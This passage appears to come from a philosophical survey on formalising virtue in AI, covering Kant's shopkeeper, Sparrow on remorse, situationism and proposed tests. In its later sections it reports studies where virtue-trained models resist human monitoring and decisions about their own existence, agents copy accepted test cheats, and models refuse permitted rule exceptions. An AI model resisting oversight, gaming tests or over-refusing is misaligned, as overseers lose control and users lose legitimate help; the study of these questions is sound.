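where q(o) is the predicted probability of outcome o and c(o) is the weight that C gives it. Suppose the first plan gives the sanctuary a 10 per cent chance of surviving and the second gives it 90 per cent. If C gives survival a weight of 0.9 and collapse 0.1, the first plan has a risk of about 1.76 and the second has none. If a designer swaps the two weights, the risks swap too, and the agent prefers to let the sanctuary die. The free energy equation is the same in both cases, like the equation that the nurse and the torturer share.

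Adding up everyone's free energy does not remove this dependence. Including the sanctuary is a moral decision, as was giving a coupled agent's partner a weight. The total also reflects what the agents have come to expect. A tyrant who expects obedience is surprised when he doesn't get it, while people who have known only hunger may fully expect another hungry year. An agent that reduced everyone's surprise could therefore end up serving the tyrant.

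The example has two further problems. Lerma and Peñaloza allow the agent to give a community less priority when data about it are uncertain, so a village could lose water because its sensors were broken. They also say the agent may choose the plan with the lower total even if it conflicts with a short-term obligation, although the logical part of the design is supposed to exclude forbidden actions first. So it is unclear whether the agent would always have to follow their duty not to leave a community without water for more than a day. They acknowledge that the calculations may be intractable and that the ethical goals remain imprecise. Their framework could help an agent pursue several goals under uncertainty, but people would still have to supply the goals.

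### A good basin and a bad one

A looser proposal, from online discussion of AI safety, describes character as having two "attractors", or stable patterns it tends to settle into. Love, truthfulness, courage, justice and mercy belong to the positive attractor, and their distortions, such as selfishness, deceit and vengeance, belong to the negative one. According to the proposal, developers should try to shape an AI system's character so that it settles firmly into the positive pattern, where it would stay good without constant supervision.

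The picture is partly plausible. Telling the truth builds trust, which makes it easier to be truthful again, and a small choice can matter a great deal when a person could go either way. But the proposal does not specify its variables, how to measure them or what equations they follow, so nobody can yet test whether there are two basins. Its list of virtues draws on Christian theology, and its supporters label one basin positive before analysing any dynamics. A deep basin would make a character hard to change, whether it was good or bad.

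One reason the proposal gives for preferring the positive basin is that virtues generate more of themselves, whereas vices are parasitic, existing only as distortions of virtues, and eventually consume themselves. But parasites can last as long as their hosts do. Lying depends on honesty in one way, since nobody would believe liars if everyone lied, yet a society can contain a steady minority of liars. Dependence also does not show that something is bad. Mercy and forgiveness are not vices, although mercy exists only where somebody deserves punishment and forgiveness only where somebody has done wrong.

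### Systems that revise their own targets

The nurse and the torturer had fixed targets, but people can question and change their aims. Lerma and Peñaloza's agent can also shift its preferences "based on context" as the drought continues. If a system could correct a bad target, it might seem that nobody would need to supply a good one.

Whether revising a target helps depends on what drives the revision. Suppose the nurse runs out of medicine and the prisoner's pain stays at 6. If her target moves halfway towards the actual level at each step, it goes from 1 to 3.5, 4.75 and about 5.4. The gap between the target and the actual level has almost closed, but the prisoner is in as much pain as before. Similarly, an agent in a long drought could come to prefer a valley without wildlife.

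The nurse could instead revise her target by a higher standard, such as what an informed prisoner would ask for, and the torturer could revise his by what his commander would ask for. Both would then have a second loop above the first, and the two second loops could again be identical apart from their targets. Clarke-Doane's argument applies at every level, because for any standard for choosing between standards, there is another that favours the other choice. Ney answers a similar worry with an idealised inquiry open to everyone a practice affects, which gives the prisoner a say. But the torturer's standard gives the prisoner no say, however many loops are added.

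A defender might look for values that a system would keep after every possible revision. If systems with very different starting points all arrived at the same values, their agreement would be better evidence that those values are good than the stability of any one system. The disagreement between Putnam and Nozick gives some reason to doubt that such systems would agree. Agreement would also be weak evidence if the systems had all learned to ignore the same people.

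People, like machines, have no standard that proves its own authority. They can still revise their aims for the better, as Lonnie did, when the revision responds to something that matters. If the nurse lowers her target because the prisoner says he is still in pain, she has learned something about what he needs, whereas raising it because the medicine has run out only makes her own job easier. Either change can bring her system to rest, so she needs another reason to prefer the first, and the prisoner's pain is that reason.

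## Whether acting well is enough without the right reasons

Suppose one nurse lowers her target in response to the prisoner's continuing pain, and another makes the same change because she expects an inspector that afternoon. Most people would call only the first nurse kind, even though the prisoner's pain would follow the same curve under both. To account for this judgement, a defender of the identity claim can't equate kindness with the curve alone, and has to show that the difference between the nurses' reasons is also part of a pattern that someone could formalise.

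### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. He does this because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. Kant says that the shopkeeper does what duty requires but that his honesty has no moral worth, which is the value an act has because of the agent's reason for doing it. His customers still pay a fair price, so they have no grounds for complaint.

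His reason starts to matter when circumstances change. Suppose he could gain £5 by overcharging a customer, would lose £200 in trade if anyone found out, and puts the chance of discovery at p. If he cares only about money, he is honest when

200p > 5, or p > 0.025.

The value of p might be 0.1 with neighbours, who compare prices, so he charges them fairly, but it might be 0.01 with a tourist who leaves tomorrow, so he overcharges her. A shopkeeper who is honest because cheating would wrong the customer does not consider p. In a town without tourists, nobody could tell the two shopkeepers apart by watching them.

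Kant's standard for moral worth is severe. He compares a man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy with a man whose grief has deadened his sympathy but who helps from duty, and finds moral worth only in what the grieving man does. Aristotle would disagree, since he thinks virtuous people enjoy acting well. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly proposes a less severe standard, on which an act has moral worth when the agent responds to whatever makes it right. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim, a man escaping from slavery, while mistakenly believing that he is doing wrong. Huck cannot turn Jim in because he has come to see him as a person.

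On Arpaly's view, the two shopkeepers differ in what their choices depend on. A program's choices could likewise depend on p or on the harm to the customer. The shopkeeper example therefore refutes an identity claim based only on conduct, but a defender can include the causes of conduct in the pattern. Including them also makes it possible to test part of Aristotle's requirement that people choose good acts for their own sake.

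### Whether anyone answers for the act

Some critics think a machine's actions could depend on the right features of a situation and the machine could still lack virtue, because nobody would care about a customer, feel bad about cheating her or answer for it afterwards. A simulation of kindness might contain no kindness, just as a model of planetary orbits exerts no gravitational pull. But a simulation of someone adding 2 and 3 does produce a sum, so the comparison with orbits can't settle the question until we know whether caring is like gravity or addition in this respect.

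In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) gives a fuller argument, based on the work of the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If treatment stops, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If it continues, he will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly.

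Adam seems shallow, but nobody would think that of a man who used an app to calculate his mortgage payments or followed a good mechanic's advice about his car. Sparrow explains the difference by saying that moral problems belong to particular people. Anyone competent can do the borrower's calculation for him. Adam can ask for advice, but the decision remains his, and if he comes to think it was wrong, he will feel remorse for what he himself did.

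Gaita also holds that the force of moral advice depends on who gives it. A woman who had to make the same decision about her own father may help Adam see what is at stake. Someone who repeats her words glibly may teach him nothing, and the same words printed on a tea towel would be banal. In Gaita's terms, she can "stand behind" her words because her life shows that she understands them. Sparrow argues that machines have no such lives, and that they lack faces and bodies expressive enough for people to tell a wise machine from a foolish one. He thinks a machine can offer moral advice only in the way a book can.

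The example of Adam does not support the whole conclusion. He would have been just as shallow if he had phoned a wise friend and done what she said without thinking. His fault is handing over the decision, so we can learn little about the adviser from his example. Acting well also does not require moral authority, since an anonymous donor may be generous even if nobody knows anything about her life.

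Sparrow's point about remorse matters more for the identity claim. He argues that a machine's decisions are not decisions *for it*, because it makes no sense to think that guilt could blight its life or that forgiveness could transform it. Mohammadi and Yavari's simulated guilt illustrates his point, because it is only a number that soon fades and could not blight anyone's life. Sparrow concludes that the people who design and use such machines must answer for what the machines do. Like the argument that judges must be open to judgement themselves, his argument makes morality depend on the agent's place among other people.

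### Caring as a pattern of causes and effects

Functionalists reply that caring and remorse are themselves patterns. In their view, a state counts as a particular kind of mental state because of its role, meaning what causes it, what it does, and how it interacts with other states. Fear, for example, is the state that danger typically causes and that makes an animal watchful and ready to flee. An octopus could have it even though its brain is very different from ours.

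Caring about someone has a more complicated role. The other person's trouble draws the carer's attention, changes her plans and outweighs some costs to herself. Only the person's actual recovery satisfies her. If she caused the trouble, she remembers it, wants to make amends to that person and behaves differently afterwards. The repaired version of Yoshida and Man's coupled agent has one part of this pattern, because it would not cut its link to a hungry partner. It has no memory of harming anyone and no concept of apology. A functionalist can therefore agree with Sparrow that today's simple agents feel no remorse, but attribute this to the missing parts of the pattern, which a builder might add.

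The dispute is then about consciousness. Suppose a machine has the entire pattern but no experience, so that a patient's suffering changes everything it does but it feels nothing. A functionalist can answer that such a machine is impossible, because having the pattern is all there is to having the experience. Or they can answer that the machine would care anyway, because caring does not require feeling. The second answer has some merit, since a father still cares about his daughter during a dreamless sleep. But the critic can reply that he would feel something on waking if he learned that she was hurt.

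The critic must also assume that caring requires at least the capacity to feel, and that a machine could have the whole pattern without that capacity. Someone who accepts only the first assumption has no objection to a machine that does feel. Behavioural tests cannot settle the matter, because both sides expect the machine to behave the same way.

Sparrow tries to avoid speculating about hidden experiences. Following Wittgenstein, he says that people ordinarily see grief in a friend's face rather than infer it from evidence, but that no amount of output from a machine could remove the doubt about what lies behind it. A machine could overcome this doubt only if it had an expressive body and a place in people's daily lives, and he suspects that it would then be unclear whether it was still a machine. This argument gives faces too much importance. A woman whose face is completely paralysed can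 feel remorse, and her friends can learn of it from what she writes and how she treats the person she hurt. Sparrow could reply that they understand her because she is human. But then her humanity makes the difference, and he would need to explain why only humans, or creatures very like them, can have what matters.

### Whether people have lasting virtues

Virtue is supposed to be a lasting disposition, but some psychologists doubt that many people have such dispositions. Watts (2024) reviews the evidence in *The Role of Cognitive Architectures in the Modelling of Human Virtue*. In a classic study, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May found only very weak correlations between children's truthfulness at home and at school. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that personality in general depends much more on the situation than people suppose. Philosophers who draw the same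 conclusion about virtue are called situationists.

In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked students at a Princeton seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Among students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who believed they were late. Students assigned to talk about the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger, were not clearly more likely to help. Some of the hurried students may have been torn between the man and the people waiting for them, so their failure to stop need not mean indifference, but a small change in the schedule still had a large effect on whether students helped.

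Watts adds that a person often has some parts of virtue without the others. Many people who fail to help in an emergency sincerely believe that they are the kind of person who would. People can also feel wretched about behaving badly and continue to do it, and how guilty they feel has little connection to how well they behave. If so, Mohammadi and Yavari's guilt signal, which greatly reduced offences, may work better than real guilt. Watts suspects that the gap between values and conduct arises because people have two modes of thinking, one intuitive and bodily and the other conceptual, which can conflict. The builder of a virtuous machine would want to remove this gap, although an accurate model of human virtue would have to reproduce it.

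Defenders of character traits have two main replies. The simpler one is that a single act is a poor measure of a trait. Suppose a child's honesty on any one occasion correlates at only r = 0.2 with honesty on any other. The correlation between averages taken over two separate sets of n occasions is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For n = 20, this is 4/4.8, or about 0.83, so twenty occasions reveal a stable difference that two would hide. But averages are better evidence of traits than of virtues. A child who lies on 4 occasions in 20 is reliably more honest than one who lies on 12, yet nobody could rely on her to tell the truth.

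The other reply, which Mischel himself developed with Yuichi Shoda, is that traits are stable if–then patterns. Suppose Ana often lies to teachers but almost never to friends, while Ben does the opposite. They may tell the same number of lies, and their honesty with teachers is a poor guide to their honesty with friends, yet each is predictable. The two psychologists and their colleague Jack Wright found such patterns among children at a summer camp. One child might become aggressive when other children teased him and another when adults warned him, and many children kept the same pattern over the summer.

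Treating a virtue as an if–then pattern suits anyone who wants to formalise character, since a programmer can easily write one. But the shopkeeper who charges a fair price if customers might notice overcharging also follows an if–then pattern, and he may follow it for forty years without it being a virtue. For a pattern to be a virtue, its conditions have to match what matters morally, such as whether a lie would protect someone from a murderer, and ignore what doesn't, such as whether anyone is watching.

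### Training a model to have a character

Two studies from 2026 tried to give language models an ethical character and then tested how far it extended. Both used a list of principles called a constitution. A model answers a request, often a harmful one. The same model or a different one then criticises the answer using the constitution and rewrites it, and the researchers train the model on the rewritten answers.

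Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, trained a small model, Mistral 7B, only to be helpful. More than 90 per cent of its answers to dangerous requests were unsafe. They then made versions of it using four constitutions, based on virtue ethics, duties, consequences, and subordination to human beings. Each version learned from 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 answers to harmful requests. The harmful requests were of many kinds for some versions and of only one kind, either harassment or illegal acts, for others.

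The effects of the narrow training spread to other behaviour. On a broad safety test, even the version that improved least gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original. Models also came to express the outlook of their constitutions. For example, on 360 statements about ethical beliefs, those trained on consequences moved towards utilitarian views and away from strict rules. The researchers think a model learns to imitate many characters from human writing, and that later training selects one. The virtue result is the hardest to interpret, because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics. Agreeing that one tries to be honest and brave is also poor evidence of honesty or courage, as the research on bystanders shows.

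Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested conduct as well. The ten articles of their full virtue constitution, drawn from the *Nicomachean Ethics*, direct a model to judge every instruction instead of simply obeying it, to be truthful and fair, to resist being shaped by rewards and approval, and to refuse its own degradation. The final article makes the model's own rational flourishing its ultimate good, and describes helping others as "the arena of this excellence, not its substitute". A minimal version replaces these articles with one sentence, such as "Be virtuous", so the model must supply its own idea of virtue. The researchers wrote ten such sentences and drew one at random for each revision. A third constitution makes the model subordinate, and takes its principles from Aristotle's account of the natural slave.

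The table shows results for a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B. The control learned only from helpful answers, without a constitution. In the last two tests, models worked as email assistants in imaginary organisations.

| Result | Control | Full virtue | Minimal virtue | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the risky answer to statements about power and independence | 49.8% | 49.7% | 47.4% | 29.1% |
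| Complied with harmful requests | 11.1% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Acted against a decision affecting its own work or existence | 54.3% | 51.2% | 43.7% | 29.3% |
| Authorised a harmful act on its employer's orders | 17.5% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 63.0% |

Models trained for virtue were much less willing than subordinate models to do harm on orders or to accept others' decisions about them. Del Pinal and colleagues think this follows from what virtue is. On the Aristotelian view, a rational agent flourishes by choosing its own projects, improving itself and demanding reasons from anyone who interferes. People admire these traits in one another, but if an AI system far more capable than humans had them, humans would no longer fully control their own future. Making the system subordinate would reduce this danger but make it more useful to people with bad aims.

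The title of their paper overstates the evidence. In most of the tests on Qwen, training for virtue left the model about as resistant as the control or less so. The exception was a series of conversations in which someone pressed the model to give up a power or position. There it resisted more, scoring 5.95 on a ten-point scale against the control's 4.83. When the researchers gave an ordinary safety-trained version of Mistral 7B further training on virtue, its rate of risky answers rose from 32 to 53 per cent. But that training included answers about power and oversight, among them a refusal to accept constant monitoring, so the model had partly learned its resistance from direct examples.

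The measures of danger also count some harmless behaviour. A model could be marked as risky for wanting to be more creative, or for politely asking its employer to reconsider a decision, as a conscientious human employee sometimes would. The full constitution is a narrow reading of virtue. It describes the agent's excellence and dignity at length but treats helping others as valuable mainly because it exercises that excellence. It has no article on compassion, mercy or accepting correction from others, although a wise new surgeon welcomes supervision because she knows she may be wrong. The minimal constitution, which leaves virtue undefined, produced less resistance in the email test. This suggests that some of the resistance came from the ten articles rather than from the idea of virtue.

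The results also resemble findings from research on people. Across ten situations, Qwen with the full virtue constitution authorised the harmful act in none of 240 runs when it involved misusing a former client's credentials, but in 48 per cent when it involved launching a drug with an unresolved safety problem. In one drug-launch run, Qwen recognised the danger to patients in its private notes but concluded that its role was to carry out the plan, even though the constitution demanded independent judgement. The constitution's effect also varied by model. Mistral Large, trained on it with a somewhat different mixture of examples, authorised harmful acts in 63 per cent of runs, compared with 78 per cent for its control.

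### Honest until a cheat is accepted

A model can also behave well alone but badly among other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test each. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

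All the agents were instructed not to cheat, and 7 per cent did so when working alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted. Of the agents that saw only honest work in the record, 4 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

The agents might have copied the cheat because it showed them a method, or because its acceptance seemed to give permission. Vaid separated these explanations by changing one thing at a time. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, although the method was still there to copy. When lone agents were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, cheating rose from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68, although they had seen no cheat. Apparent permission therefore matters, but it cannot be the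 whole explanation, since most agents still copied the cheat after the reversal.

These agents resemble the shopkeeper. Their honesty depended on what the system seemed to reward, which a fair observer could not have guessed from watching them work alone. But the change did not last as a change of character would. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. The underlying model never changed, so any lasting disposition is a conditional tendency in the model to cheat more often after seeing cheating accepted.

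The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. An honest agent would do the same, but every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the model's honesty might not extend to other kinds of task. Vaid notes that another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

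### What behaviour reveals about reasons

Vaid's method also works for the shopkeeper. To find out why he is honest, an investigator can lower the chance of discovery and hold everything else fixed. If he starts to overcharge, respect for his customers was not enough to keep him honest. If he remains honest, the investigator can remove another selfish reason, such as the praise he enjoys, and try again. This gives better evidence than asking him, or than reading a model's written reasoning, which can leave out the real causes of what it does. Many of Vaid's agents cited the cheat's acceptance as their reason for copying it, but the evidence that acceptance made a difference came from changing the label.

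Sometimes a single well-chosen case distinguishes two motives that usually lead to the same behaviour. In Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn's training examples, both the virtuous and the subordinate assistant refuse to explain how to pick a pocket. The virtuous assistant cites its integrity, and the subordinate one cites its service to humanity. But when someone asks whether they would be happy for humans to monitor their every move, the virtuous assistant refuses and the subordinate one agrees.

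No finite series of tests can rule out every other motive for acting well. A shopkeeper who stays honest with tourists may believe that God is watching, and an agent that passes every test may have learned to recognise tests. Wittgenstein described a similar difficulty with a pupil whose answers up to 1000 fit two different rules. Looking inside the agent can help. Vaid trained a detector on the internal activity that accompanied explicit permission to cheat in a small open model. On a scale where explicit permission scored 1 and working alone scored 0, seeing an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and seeing the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. This supports the view that the model treated acceptance partly as permission, but it does not show whether the model felt anything.

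Motives are uncertain in people as well as machines. Kant thought nobody could be certain that an apparently dutiful act, even their own, had no hidden self-interest behind it. People still learn whom to trust by seeing what others do when cheating would be easy and safe. With machines, they should rely even more on such tests and much less on expressions of feeling. A friend's tears during an apology are evidence of remorse because people seldom cry like that without it. A language model has learned from many human apologies, so it could write a moving one whether or not anything inside it functioned as remorse does in a person.

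## What an adequate formal account would have to capture

Changing one circumstance at a time can reveal why a shopkeeper is honest, and the same method can settle part of the dispute over formal accounts of virtue. Whatever critics say such an account leaves out can become a requirement, with a test that a model could fail. Six requirements cover the main objections:

1. Sensitivity to the case: the system departs from its own rule when the case calls for it, and only then.
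2. Concern: it still helps when it could switch off its own distress instead.
3. Leniency without gain: it can spare someone it will never meet again.
4. Open targets: it can discover that its own target is wrong.
5. Durability: its disposition survives new incentives and new company.
6. Unity: its virtues correct one another, so that it is not merciful where mercy would be unjust.

### Departing from a rule

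DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people and 13 language models ten scenarios, each with a stated policy and a reason to break it. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10. When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3 per cent of people bought it. People also considered the size of the breach. Most approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 90.6 per cent refused one 15 miles outside it.

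The models, which have since been replaced, refused almost everything, even when the breach was small. Telling them to reason as virtue ethicists made little difference. GPT-4o still declined to buy the flour, citing integrity and respect for the friend's wishes.

Training worked better. Before training, GPT-4o's refusal rates differed from people's by an average of 42.6 percentage points. After training on 50 people's decisions about a scenario and their explanations, the gap fell to 15.9 points on that scenario and 23.6 on unfamiliar ones. Training on yes-or-no answers alone helped GPT-4o less, but it helped Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly more than training with explanations did, so the study does not show that a model has to learn people's reasons. The study also measures agreement with ordinary Americans, whose decisions may not be wise.

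A system that broke every rule would also buy the flour, so the test needs cases where the rule should stand and cases where a changed detail should make no difference. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes a proposal for such tests by the philosopher Joshua May and researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. For example, planning a surprise party can justify lying to one's spouse, but the day of the week should make no difference.

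The system should also have to find the important detail for itself. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) criticises earlier tests for pointing out the moral features in advance and for rarely checking whether a model can tell that it needs more information. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) formalises the same concern by separating the context, c, from the agent's estimate of it, ĉ. If two agents respond identically to any given description of a situation, a test that supplies the description cannot detect that one of them is much worse at working out which description is true.

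Finally, an agent may break a rule without using judgement. The coding scheme in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) separates agents that weigh a rule and override it from agents that mention the rule but never treat it as a constraint. Only the first kind has decided to make an exception, and that decision may still be bad. For example, an agent may break the law because it expects the profit to exceed the fine.

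### Switching off the distress

Batson's experiment with Elaine, a woman who appeared to receive electric shocks, is a good model for testing concern. *The Development of Altruism with Special Reference to Human Relationships* gives the proportions of students who offered to take her place.

| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike them | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like them | 91% | 82% |

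For coupled agents like Yoshida and Man's, the equivalent of leaving is an action that cuts the link to the partner's hunger. The agents would need to predict what the action does, because an agent that has never tried it might pass the test through ignorance. A designer could also cheat by forbidding that one action. The experimenter should therefore offer several escapes, such as moving out of sight, and should also offer them when the partner is safe and well fed, because an agent that cares about its partner has no reason to refuse them then.

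### Sparing someone for nothing

An experimenter can test for mercy by independently varying whether the judge will deal with the offender again and how much the offender is already suffering. The sentence will change with the offender's suffering if the judge is merciful, and with the prospect of dealing with the offender again if the judge is strategic. Generous tit-for-tat fails this test because it forgives only when another meeting is likely enough.

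A trained program should state what the offender deserves before it passes sentence, because a light sentence may otherwise come from misjudging that rather than from mercy. Training may also have taught the program to give answers that its scorer will approve of, so the experimenter should vary whether the test gives any sign that answers will be scored.

DiSorbo and colleagues' study offers some indirect evidence. When a family earned one dollar too much to qualify for welfare benefits, 79.1 per cent of people approved the benefits anyway, although the decision was one-off and they had nothing to gain. The evidence is indirect because the family had done no wrong, so these people were relaxing a rule rather than sparing an offender.

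### Finding that the target is wrong

The ethical regulator would fail a test of open targets by design. In *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm*, Ashby (2022) explains that his term "ethical behaviour" does not include ethical reasoning or questioning. The regulator therefore cannot detect that one of its rules is cruel.

To test other systems, an experimenter could give them a bad target along with evidence of the harm it does. A system passes if it changes both the target and its conduct in response to that evidence, but not in response to an equally forceful complaint that has no basis. It also must not change them just because the target has become hard to reach, as the nurse does by accepting more pain when the medicine runs out.

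Conduct must be measured separately because a system may identify what is wrong with a rule and still follow it. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a language model to help write 1,290 cases, most of them requests for help in evading rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. In one, a journalist wants to get round an authoritarian government's censorship. Across 18 versions of models from seven families, the models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests to evade such rules, but in 57.5 per cent of cases they engaged with the reason why the rule did not deserve obedience. Even if every helpful answer engaged with that reason, about a third of all answers must have done so and still refused. Some of these refusals may have been sensible caution, since a model cannot check what a user tells it.

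The standard for judging a target wrong has to come from outside the model. In Zare's formal sketch, V(c) is the set of states that count as a good response in context c. Researchers can measure how far a system is from V(c) only after someone has decided, as a moral judgement, which states belong in it. Ney's standard, an inquiry open to everyone affected, gives one workable test, in which the system should revise its target when those people give reasons it can check.

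### Keeping a disposition in new company

Ghasemi and Crowley's critique and roadmap, *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025), makes durability central. They argue that researchers who train agents by reward usually judge them by whether they break rules or how much reward they collect. They propose treating a virtue as a stable feature of an agent's policy, its whole way of choosing actions, and testing it with two interventions. A partner swap replaces the agent's companions, and an incentive flip changes the rewards, for example so that lying is rewarded. The experimenter then reports how much of each trait remains. An agent that told the truth 90 per cent of the time before the flip and 45 per cent afterwards would have kept half its honesty.

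These interventions can distinguish between agents that broke no rules and earned the same total reward in training, which checking rules and adding up rewards cannot do. An agent's behaviour can also be affected by the agents around it. In Vaid's study, most agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Ghasemi and Crowley also want researchers to report moral trade-offs openly. A policy that scores 8 for safety and 4 for fairness has the same total as one that scores 6 for each, so reporting only the total would hide the difference. Open reporting therefore also requires more than a single total, though somebody must still choose which policy to use.

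Other parts of the roadmap are less of a departure. One is a filter that blocks forbidden actions, which is an ordinary rule check. Another is affinity-based reinforcement learning, an existing method that pulls an agent towards a "virtue prior", a template of how often a good agent would take each action. The agent maximises

E[R] − λL,

where E[R] is its expected reward, L is the average squared difference between its action probabilities and the template's, and λ sets the strength of the pull.

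Suppose an agent can only lie or tell the truth, the template tells the truth 90 per cent of the time, and each lie earns g. If p is the agent's probability of telling the truth, it maximises g(1 − p) − λ(p − 0.9)², which gives

p = 0.9 − g/(2λ),

as long as the result is not below 0. With λ = 5, a gain of 1 per lie leaves the agent truthful 80 per cent of the time. A gain of 4 reduces that to 50 per cent, and a gain of 9 to zero. A larger λ makes honesty more expensive to buy, but the penalty is still just another term in a single total. Researchers tested the method in a simulation based on the video game *Papers, Please*, and it moved behaviour towards the template even when they varied the chance of arrest. They used only one agent, so they could not swap its partners.

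Ghasemi and Crowley report no experiments of their own, and they ask whether any agent of this kind can ultimately avoid reducing ethics to one reward. Their interventions are useful either way, because they measure what an agent does after training.

Zare proposes a complementary test in which an experimenter disturbs a system's internal states for a while, then stops and checks whether its earlier disposition returns. Almost any system drifts back once the disturbance stops, so the experimenter needs to compare it with a system that behaved identically beforehand but only because of its instructions. Zare adds that a vicious disposition can recover just as well as a virtuous one.

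### Virtues that correct one another

The unity of the virtues is the idea that nobody can fully have one virtue without the others. McDowell defends a strong version, in which the virtues are all aspects of one sensitivity. The idea seems to conflict with experience, since some soldiers are brave but stingy. Its defenders can reply that a stingy soldier's courage will fail when it requires him to give something up. A formal account can leave this argument open and meet a weaker requirement, that a system exercising one virtue should take account of what the others require.

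The sentencing rule s = d − kh, which takes k months off a deserved sentence for each point of hardship, shows how a model can fail. Suppose two men each deserve 24 months and have a hardship score of 5, but one has threatened a witness, who will be in danger once that man is free. With k = 2, both men serve 14 months. Raising k to 4 makes the rule more merciful, but it cuts both sentences to 4 months. A judge whose mercy was informed by justice would extend it to the man who made no threat without putting the witness at risk.

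A programmer could add a term for witnesses, but McDowell would predict another exception. The test should therefore use conflicts the designers did not foresee. It should also accept more than one answer where the values are incommensurable. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) similarly recommends allowing several reasonable paths through a case.

In Ghasemi and Crowley's proposed architecture, a "context router" handles conflict by choosing between a policy based on virtue and one that maximises good outcomes, after the filter has removed forbidden actions. The router, rather than the virtue policy, therefore decides when to act on virtue. For Aristotle, that decision takes practical wisdom, so the router would need practical wisdom itself. Ghasemi and Crowley hope that it could learn from dealing with other agents.

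### The main models compared

In the table, "tested" means someone ran an experiment or worked out the result mathematically, whether or not the model passed. "Assumed" means a designer supplied the feature or an author argued for it without a test.

| Model | Case | Concern | Leniency without gain | Open targets | Durability | Unity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical regulator | Assumed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Assumed | Assumed |
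| Stenseke's agents | Assumed | Assumed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Simulated guilt | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Tested in part | Not addressed |
| Homeostatic coupling | Tested in part | Assumed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Forgiving strategies | Not addressed | Not addressed | Tested: fails | Not addressed | Tested | Not addressed |
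| Metacognitive control | Assumed | Assumed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Kanwal and colleagues' learned policy | Assumed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Affinity-based learning | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Tested in part | Not addressed |
| Training on human exceptions | Tested | Not addressed | Tested in part | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
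| Ney's organisational account | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

Some entries are lenient. The coupled agents responded to only one feature of a case, their partner's hunger. Forgiving strategies persist in a population, which is different from a trait lasting in one agent. Stenseke gave all the agents in each run the same kind of goal, so he never tested how generous agents fare among selfish ones. Kanwal and colleagues' virtuous agent is unified only by definition, because it has a single policy for every situation.

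Combining the best parts of several models might not meet all six requirements, because durability and open targets conflict. A large λ that keeps bribes from changing a good template also keeps criticism from correcting a bad one. An adequate system would have to distinguish reasons from bribes, so that it keeps its template when only the incentives change but revises it when given a good reason.

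### What critics think no test could settle

Durability is the least disputed requirement. Critics and defenders can agree on whether an agent stayed honest after its incentives were reversed, and on whether a system put justice before mercy in a particular case. McDowell's stronger claim about unity is harder to test, because a system that weighs separate virtues might give the same verdicts as a person with a single way of seeing.

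On sensitivity to the case, Groff and Symons would deny that a program had practical wisdom even if it judged every case well. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* finds that current models can weigh moral considerations reasonably in structured dilemmas, but accepts that this does not show whether they judge for the right sort of reasons. May doubts that current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be, and therefore wants better tests.

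On leniency, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez hold that a judge must be open to the same judgement as the defendant. Anyone can check this without testing the judge's mercy, and a machine that no court can punish fails the requirement however it passes sentence. When a system's targets are open to revision, a test can show whether it revises them by a given standard, but Clarke-Doane would say that adopting the standard takes a commitment that no test result can replace.

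Concern is the hardest case. Sparrow thinks that a machine's decisions cannot matter to it as a person's do, so a machine that refused to switch off its own distress would not show that it cared. Zare suggests a way to test part of this objection. An experimenter could give one agent a computing allowance that really runs out and merely tell another that its allowance is running out. If agents reorganised their planning only when the allowance was really running out, their behaviour would depend on their own condition and not just on what they were told about it. Zare does not claim this would show that an agent felt anything, and a machine that guarded its own allowance might still care nothing for anyone else.
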